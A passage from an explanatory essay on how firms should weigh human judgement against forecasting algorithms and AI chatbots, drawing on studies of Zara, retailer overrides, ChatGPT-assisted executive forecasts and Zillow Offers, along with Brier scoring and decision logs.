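Zara tried to change this by altering the screen. In 2011 it began showing managers their revenue from each group of products as a share of what the stock would have earned at full price. This made no clear difference. A year later it added the manager's own figure for the same week of the previous year, and franchise managers followed the system about 9.5 percentage points more often. Among the quarter who had followed it least, the increase was about 15 points. Because Zara changed every country's screen at once, the researchers had to compare the franchises with Zara's own stores, and other changes in the franchises could have contributed. The simplest reading is that managers needed a reference point to make sense of the revenue figure.

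Overrides can also reflect pressure from other people. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics’ performance* describes a study of one product category at a car-parts retailer, where managers overrode 48% of the model's stocking recommendations. About four in five of those overrides, or 38% of all decisions, were probably mistakes. Managers did better with new products and unpredictable demand. Their overrides reduced the stock only 7% of the time for company-owned stores, but 37% of the time for independent stores, whose owners were reluctant to tie up cash, and those decisions were worse. Asking managers for a written reason would help a firm distinguish overrides made because an owner complained from those made because a supplier expects a recall.

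*Against Your Better Judgment?* surveyed 149 forecasters and examined four organizations in depth. It concluded that many organizations would forecast more accurately if they followed basic principles such as limiting people's adjustments to a model's forecasts.

### When the adviser is a chatbot

The retailers' algorithms gave specific recommendations based on each firm's own sales. A chatbot will discuss almost any question, and the firm usually has no record of how good the chatbot's earlier answers were.

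*Research: Executives Who Used Gen AI Made Worse Predictions* (Parra-Moyano, Reinmoeller and Schmedders, 2025) reports an experiment in which nearly 300 managers and executives forecast the share price of the chipmaker Nvidia. Participants saw a chart of the recent price and privately forecast the price one month ahead (Çelebi, 2025, *AI made executives worse at stock picking*). Some then consulted ChatGPT and others talked to their peers before forecasting again. The ChatGPT users became more optimistic and overconfident, and their new forecasts were less accurate than their first ones. Those who talked to peers became more cautious and more accurate.

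The chart probably contributed, since Nvidia's price had been rising steeply. Chen, Green and colleagues (2025), in *What Does ChatGPT Make of Historical Stock Returns?*, found that language models extend recent trends too far, are too optimistic about returns and give ranges that are too narrow. An executive already impressed by the chart gets little correction from an adviser with the same tendency, but colleagues can raise doubts of their own.

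All the forecasts were of Nvidia's share price, so the result depends partly on what that price happened to do. If it had jumped, the optimists would have looked skilful. The experiment is better evidence that ChatGPT made people more confident than that it makes forecasts worse in general, especially now that the best AI forecasting systems are close to the best human forecasters.

*The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance* reports a field experiment in Kenya that measured business results instead of forecasts. Otis and colleagues gave randomly selected small-business owners access to an assistant built on GPT-4. They found no detectable effect on average revenue or profit. Owners whose businesses had been doing badly did nearly 10% worse with the assistant, while those who had been doing well may have gained more than 15%.

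The weaker owners didn't ask noticeably different questions or get different advice. The gap seems to come from which suggestions each group put into practice. An open-ended question, such as how to attract more customers, can bring back a dozen ideas, and the owner still has to work out which are worth the money. A green rating on a job test leaves much less to decide. So an adviser that offers many options may help least where judgement is weakest, and a firm can reduce the problem by asking for a choice between specific alternatives instead of a list of ideas. A longer list doesn't replace judgement. *Can AI Do Strategy?* summarises an experiment by Kanis and colleagues in which people with a language model considered more factors but showed no more foresight.

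### Too much trust and too little

In August 2026 the research company Charter surveyed 5,002 American office workers who use AI at work. *Executives are more likely to trust AI over themselves* (Peck, 2026) reports that 32.8% of executives and 34.8% of managers trust AI more than their own judgement, about twice the share of other workers (16.3%). With only 503 executives in the sample, the gap between executives and managers is too small to mean anything.

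The survey measures the trust people report, not whether they follow the advice. Since it left out people who don't use AI at work, it also overstates trust among office workers as a whole. Brian Elliott, who helped write Charter's report, suggests that executives mostly need summaries, which AI does well, while other workers handle the details, where it makes mistakes.

Trusting AI over oneself can be the right choice. In the earlier example, a manager who is right 60% of the time loses ten points of accuracy by ignoring an algorithm that is right 70% of the time, but would lose just as much by following a chatbot that is right 50% of the time. Whether a third of executives trust AI too much therefore depends on the decisions they use it for, which the survey didn't measure.

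More worryingly, Charter found that 81% of executives say they always or usually check AI output before using it, against 71% of workers, but that executives are also 3.3 times as likely to use output they doubt (Batchelder, 2026, *Everyone worries Gen Z trusts AI too much*). Elliott thinks this is because they are less afraid of losing their jobs over a mistake. Checking achieves little if people go ahead despite their doubts.

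Companies are also involving AI in decisions faster than their managers are coming to trust it. Semafor's *AI deployment in businesses outpaces trust, study finds* (2026) describes a survey of 2,700 decision-makers in 28 countries. Nearly 90% said that AI agents play some part in their organization's decisions, but only 66% said they trust such agents. SAS, a software company that sells AI products, commissioned the survey.

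The field studies mostly found that people trusted algorithms too little. Buyers rejected more than half of an algorithm's choices, and franchise managers ignored more than half of a system's prices, even though both tools had clear benefits when the companies tested them. The signs of too much trust come from chatbots, which few firms have tested on their own decisions. Because these findings cover different people in different years, they don't prove that managers trust less accurate tools more. But they suggest that a manager's comfort with a tool is a poor guide to its accuracy, since a chatbot's fluent explanations may be easier to trust than a spreadsheet of stock removals.

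### Dividing up the kitchen firm's decisions

The kitchen firm can use different arrangements for different decisions. The spare-parts buyers lost money when they overrode the algorithm on products with a long history, so the firm can follow the model when it reorders established pans and lids, unless somebody reports a relevant fact that the model lacks.

For the forty proposals on Monday, limited overrides make more sense. Each buyer can write down a top ten before seeing the model's, so that the model doesn't influence their opinion and the firm can see where they disagree. Buyers can correct any input that is wrong or out of date, such as a supplier's delivery record, and the model then recalculates the ranking. They can also replace up to two of the model's ten choices if they name a fact the model doesn't have. Hoffman and colleagues mention later theoretical work by Alex Frankel showing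 that a cap on exceptions can be a firm's best policy. Two is only a starting point, because the right number depends on how good the buyers' exceptions turn out to be.

The app-controlled oven is different because no model has a record of such launches. A model's estimate should therefore count as one opinion among several, and a group of people who have each made a separate estimate should decide.

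Rules like these can fail if the firm treats failed overrides and failed recommendations differently. If a buyer is blamed for a failed override but nobody is blamed for a failed recommendation, the buyer's safest course is to approve the jar opener and keep quiet about the fire at the factory. If the firm instead credits buyers for successful overrides but blames the model for its failures, buyers will override too often. Hoffman and colleagues also warn that limiting managers' discretion can demoralize them, and some of those managers have useful information. The firm should judge a buyer on whether the stated fact was true and relevant, not on how one launch turned out.

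## Keeping score and correcting course

A firm can judge a buyer's reason separately from the result only if someone wrote the reason down first. After a launch fails, people tend to remember having had doubts, and after it succeeds they remember being sure. A decision log guards against this. On the day of each decision, the kitchen firm would record:

- what counts as success, and when the firm will check
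- the probabilities from the model, the buyers and the simple rule, each made separately
- the choice, the stake and the person responsible
- the main reason, including any fact behind an override
- the version of the model and the wording of the question

The last item matters because vendors often replace their models, and one version's good results are weak evidence about the next.

If the log records that a buyer dropped the jar opener because of a factory fire, the firm can later check whether the fire happened. If it was only a rumour that the buyer could easily have checked, dropping the product was a poor decision, even if the jar opener would have flopped. The log should also include rejected proposals, since a rival may later launch the same product and show how it would have sold.

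### Scoring the forecasts

The Brier score, which ForecastBench uses to compare language models with people, also works for a firm's own forecasts. If $p_i$ is the forecast for launch *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the launch succeeds and 0 if it fails, the score over *n* launches is

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(p_i - y_i)^2.$$

Lower is better. Here are five forecasts from an imaginary log:

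| Launch | Forecast | Result | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pasta tongs | 20% | Failed | (0.2 − 0)² | 0.04 |
| Spice rack | 40% | Succeeded | (0.4 − 1)² | 0.36 |
| Blue frying pan | 60% | Succeeded | (0.6 − 1)² | 0.16 |
| Silicone lid | 30% | Failed | (0.3 − 0)² | 0.09 |
| Knife sharpener | 50% | Failed | (0.5 − 0)² | 0.25 |
| **Average** | | | | **0.18** |

Forecasting the firm's overall rate of 30% for all five launches would have scored 0.25, so these forecasts were better. But a single confident mistake can erase that advantage. A 90% forecast for the knife sharpener would have raised the average score to 0.29.

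The score rewards honesty. If the true chance of success is *q* and the forecaster states *p*, the expected score is

$$q(1-q) + (p-q)^2.$$

The first term comes from luck, which no forecaster can remove. The second penalizes any forecast other than the true chance, so exaggerating or hedging makes the score worse on average. The first term also makes it unfair to compare scores on different launches. Someone who forecasts products that fail 95% of the time can score about 0.05 with no skill, while nobody can expect to beat 0.25 on launches that each have a 50% chance of success.

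The firm checks calibration by grouping similar forecasts and comparing them with outcomes. Suppose the model gave each of 100 funded launches about a 40% chance of success, and 31 succeeded. Chance typically moves that count by about five, so a shortfall of nine suggests that the model is overconfident. Until it has better evidence, the firm could treat the model's 40% forecasts as closer to 31%.

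The Brier score also reflects how well forecasts distinguish stronger launches from weaker ones, which calibration alone doesn't measure. Over the kitchen firm's 520 launches, forecasting 30% for every launch scores 0.21, while using the table of good signs, with rates from 16% to 63%, scores 0.19. Even that small improvement reflects the separation of launches with a 63% chance from those with a 16% chance.

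### How long an edge takes to show

The smaller launch firm, with its 200 launches a year, would like to know whether the model's 46% hit rate is really better than the team's 42%. Researchers usually want a test that reports a difference only 5% of the time when there is none (5% significance) and detects a real one 80% of the time (80% power). The number of launches this takes under each method is

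$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\bigl[0.46\times 0.54 + 0.42\times 0.58\bigr]}{(0.46-0.42)^2} \approx 2{,}400.$$

That makes 4,800 launches in all, or 24 years' worth. The market would have changed many times before the answer arrived.

The firm can choose a method before it has that much evidence. It has to use some method next year, and if both cost the same, it might as well use whichever is ahead. After a year with 100 launches under each, the better method will be ahead about 70% of the time. The stricter standard makes more sense when the new method is expensive or hard to abandon.

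One way to shorten the wait is to score the forecast probabilities as well as count successes, because a hit rate treats a 41% forecast and an 80% forecast as the same "yes". If the rates in the kitchen firm's table of good signs are correct, about 350 launches would be enough to show that the table forecasts better than a flat 30%, at the same 5% significance level and 80% power. The firm makes that many launches in eight months. This is easier than telling 46% from 42%, because a flat forecast is easy to beat.

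A firm can also get an answer sooner by running both methods on the same proposals and drawing lots only where they disagree, as in the test of the kitchen firm's model against a simple rule. Suppose the model and the team agree on 60% of the launches to fund. The four-point difference in hit rates must then come from the other 40%, where the rates differ by ten points, say 50% against 40%. Showing this takes about 385 disputed launches from each method. The smaller firm would get 40 from each method a year, so it would have its answer in just under ten years instead of 24.

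If the team consults the model only on proposals the team finds difficult, the model will look worse than it is. A randomized trial avoids this problem by assigning each proposal to a method by chance.

Ten years is still too long for most firms, so part of the evidence has to come from other firms. Twenty-four similar firms running the same trial would collect data on 4,800 launches in one year. A software vendor could organize this among its customers, but a buyer should ask for every customer's results, since the vendor will prefer to show the successes. Published research also helps. Grove and colleagues found that formulas seldom did worse than experts, so a firm that adopts a sensible formula for a similar task already has some evidence in its favor. The firm can then use its own log mainly to check that nothing has gone badly wrong.

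### When the market changes

A model that worked last year can fail because customers, costs or competitors have changed. The usual sign is a run of errors in the same direction, but it can take a long time to detect the failure from hit rates. If the smaller firm's true hit rate dropped from 46% to 38%, it would average 19 successes a quarter instead of 23, and chance alone typically moves that number by three or four.

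A firm can detect a change sooner in figures based on many more observations. Suppose 100,000 people visit its website each month and the share who buy something falls from 3% to 2.7%. Chance would typically move that share by only about 0.05 percentage points, so the firm can be confident within a month that something has changed, even if it doesn't yet know what.

The home-buying business of Zillow, an American property website best known for its online estimates of home values, shows how expensive a changing market can be. In 2018 the company began buying, repairing and reselling homes through Zillow Offers. On the earnings call announcing the closure of Zillow Offers (Zillow, 2021), chief executive Rich Barton said the company had wanted to make a market in homes without betting on prices. Doing so depended on forecasting prices accurately three to six months ahead. Zillow had tested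 the idea on historical data and simulations, and had told investors that it aimed to stay within two percentage points of breaking even on the homes it sold.

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76% instead. *Zillow's $6 billion home flipping business was a disaster* (Lambert, 2022) describes how the company sped up its buying, encouraged by a hot market and a record profit earlier that year. In the third quarter it bought 9,680 homes and sold only 3,032 (Michigan Public, 2021). One was a house outside Cincinnati that the owners had listed for $338,500. Zillow paid $350,000, asked for $366,000 and sold it three months later for $329,000, a loss of $21,000 before closing and holding costs.

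On 2 November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it would close Zillow Offers, its home-buying business, and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had reduced the recorded value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to sell them for. It expected to lose 5% to 7% on the homes it sold in the fourth quarter. According to Zillow's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2021, Zillow Offers sold 15,436 homes that year, and the division that included it lost $881 million before tax.

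Barton gave several reasons. The forecasts had missed in both directions by much more than the company had thought possible. The pandemic had frozen the housing market and then set off an unprecedented boom, but Barton thought it would be naive to expect no more shocks. Growing large enough to be consistently profitable would have tied up too much capital in such an unpredictable business. Shortages of labour and materials delayed repairs, so Zillow held homes longer and faced more risk from price changes. Only about 10% of the serious sellers who asked for an offer sold to Zillow.

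Someone keeping score of Zillow's forecasts would have worried before the losses began, because the 5.76% gain in the second quarter was nearly three times the limit the company had set. The forecasts were already badly wrong, but the error happened to make money. Duke's "resulting", or judging a decision by its outcome, applies to good outcomes as well as bad ones. Even in the first half of 2021, the division lost about $118 million before tax after all costs.

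Averaging over thousands of homes didn't protect Zillow, because the errors were linked. The annual report gives the typical error of Zillow's value estimates as 2.65% for homes on the market and 7.26% for homes that weren't. Errors on individual homes largely cancel across a big portfolio, but a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every home at once, as with the smaller firm's correlated launches.

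Two other problems may have made things worse. Owners know their homes better than an algorithm does and are more likely to accept an offer that is too high, so the homes Zillow bought were probably ones it had overvalued. Lambert adds that Zillow's buying probably helped push prices up, which would have distorted the sales data it used for its next forecasts.

These errors led to huge losses because Zillow bought homes so quickly. The results of each purchase took months to become clear, and Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold, so it had bought thousands more before it could learn from the earlier purchases. A firm can limit this risk by capping the number of decisions still awaiting results, and raising the cap only after earlier forecasts have proved accurate.

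In February 2022, Barton announced that homes were selling faster and at better prices than the company had projected, RISMedia reported. The closure happened because Zillow couldn't forecast prices accurately. Another large forecasting error, this time in the other direction, supports that reason, even though the better sales could make the closure look like a mistake.

### When the target replaces the goal

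When a firm rewards people for improving a number, the number may improve while the business gets worse. Suppose the smaller launch firm starts paying bonuses for its hit rate. The team switches to safe products that succeed 70% of the time but return only $16,000 when they do. Without any cheating, the hit rate rises from 46% to 70%, while the average profit per launch falls from $1,500 to $1,200.

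People can also learn to game the model. Once buyers at the kitchen firm know that customer requests raise a product's forecast, they may ask customers leading questions until somebody requests it. Requests will then appear on more proposals, and each will be weaker evidence of demand.

In both cases, the measure improves without raising profit. The firm should compare the hit rate with total profit, including later costs such as returns, and check now and then whether each sign goes with success as often as it used to.

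### When rivals use the same model

An accurate forecast can lose its value if competitors have it too, as with the silicone baking mat. In the World Economic Forum article *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026), the strategy consultant Alexandra Dobra-Kiel argues that firms using the same underlying models will develop similar blind spots, even if each feeds in different data, and that their correlated errors will leave whole industries more exposed to a shock. This is an opinion article without measurements, but correlated errors hurt a single firm in the same way when it uses one model to evaluate all its launches.

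Convergence isn't inevitable. Firms have a strong incentive not to copy one another, and a model that takes rivals into account could recommend avoiding a crowded product. But a chatbot that answers the same question for four competing shops has no information about each shop's rivals unless someone provides it.

The warning sign is that successful products become less profitable while the forecasts still rank products in roughly the right order. The baking mat, for example, may still earn back its cost but make little profit. The kitchen firm can also do a quick check before a launch by asking several widely used chatbots the same question without giving them any private data. If they all suggest the baking mat, the firm's rivals have probably received the same suggestion.

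### Options that nobody tries

A perfect record of calibration can hide a mistake, because a firm sees results only for the options it chooses. *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* (Neshenko and Ryall, 2026) presents a mathematical model of how this plays out over many years when every firm in a market lets an AI system choose its strategy. Each system predicts the results of every business model on a huge but finite list, picks the one with the best forecast and updates its beliefs from what happens.

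Neshenko and Ryall proved that such a market settles into a self-confirming equilibrium, in which each system's forecasts about its own choices become almost exactly right and each choice is the best one according to those forecasts. But forecasts about options that the system has stopped trying, or never tried, can stay wrong forever.

In their example, two firms sell the same product. The price is 100 minus the firms' total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. Each firm's AI system can choose to produce 22.5, 30 or 45 units. At the start, the systems expect a profit of 837 from producing 22.5 and 778 from producing 30, so both choose 22.5. The price is then usually 55, and each firm earns about 960 on average. These good results confirm the choice, so neither system ever tries 30. If one did while the other stayed at 22.5, it would earn about 1,080, not the 778 it expected.

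Both firms benefit from the mistake, because they would earn less if each produced 30. Customers are worse off, because the price is 55 and would be 40 if each firm produced 30. In other markets, the neglected option could be better for everyone.

This result is theoretical, with no data behind it, and it assumes very capable systems. Their list of options can run to trillions, and each system starts with a set of theories that includes a correct one. Neshenko and Ryall acknowledge that the trap doesn't depend on the chooser being a machine, so a human team that learns only from what it tries can fall into it too.

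Accepting a few proposals by lottery from those the model evaluated and rejected tests those options and adds missing results to a firm's records. If the smaller firm gave ten of its 200 places a year to such proposals, and they succeeded 30% of the time instead of 42%, the lottery would cost about $30,000 a year. Ten results can't measure a success rate precisely, but they can reveal a large error. If the firm draws all ten from a category with a predicted success rate of 20%, and the true rate is 50%, there is a 62% chance that at least five will succeed. If the prediction is right, the chance is only 3%.

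A lottery can only pick options already on the list, so *When Artificial Intelligence Does Strategy* recommends a separate, less frequent review in which managers decide whether to add new kinds of strategy or new measures of success. Persistent forecast errors or a shock to the market should trigger this review. The firm should also record each addition, so that it can tell whether later gains came from better forecasts or from new options. The model predicts that managers will often skip this work for sensible reasons, because the more profitable the present arrangement is, the more they stand to lose while the system relearns.

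### Managers who lose practice

Those reviews depend on managers who still understand the business well enough to notice what is missing. In August 2026, University of Bath professor Dirk Lindebaum and three colleagues published a model of how managers could lose that understanding in the *Academy of Management Review*. According to the university, the model concerns the practical wisdom that managers gain from experience, reflection and dealing with people.

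Managers under heavy time pressure may use generative AI as a shortcut. They stop asking questions, looking for other views and learning from what happens, and their judgement weakens. Lindebaum and colleagues call this "epistemic de-skilling". Managers' judgement can instead grow stronger when they know they will have to justify a decision, because they then have a reason to question the AI's answer and work out for themselves whatever it can't explain.

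Nordqvist (2026), in *AI shortcuts may weaken managers' judgment, researchers warn*, notes that nobody has yet tested the theory that AI weakens managers' judgment. The closest evidence Nordqvist cites is a 2025 survey of 319 people who use generative AI in office work. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in themselves reported more. Since respondents described their own behaviour, the survey can't show that AI caused the difference.

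A firm can use its decision log to test the theory on its own staff. Every year, the kitchen firm can score the buyers' separate forecasts and the model's on the same launches. If the buyers' scores get worse while the model's stay level, or if their forecasts drift so close to the model's that they add nothing, that would suggest the buyers are losing practice. Worse scores could also mean that the market has become harder for people to read.

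Buyers are most at risk of losing their forecasting skill when the model is doing well, because few people then see a reason to keep making their own forecasts. The firm could set aside one Monday a month on which the buyers choose all ten launches without the model. If their hit rate is four points lower on those days, the cost would be about $1,000 a launch at the smaller firm's payoffs, or $120,000 a year for 120 launches. Asking for written forecasts every week gives the buyers much of the same practice and takes only their time.
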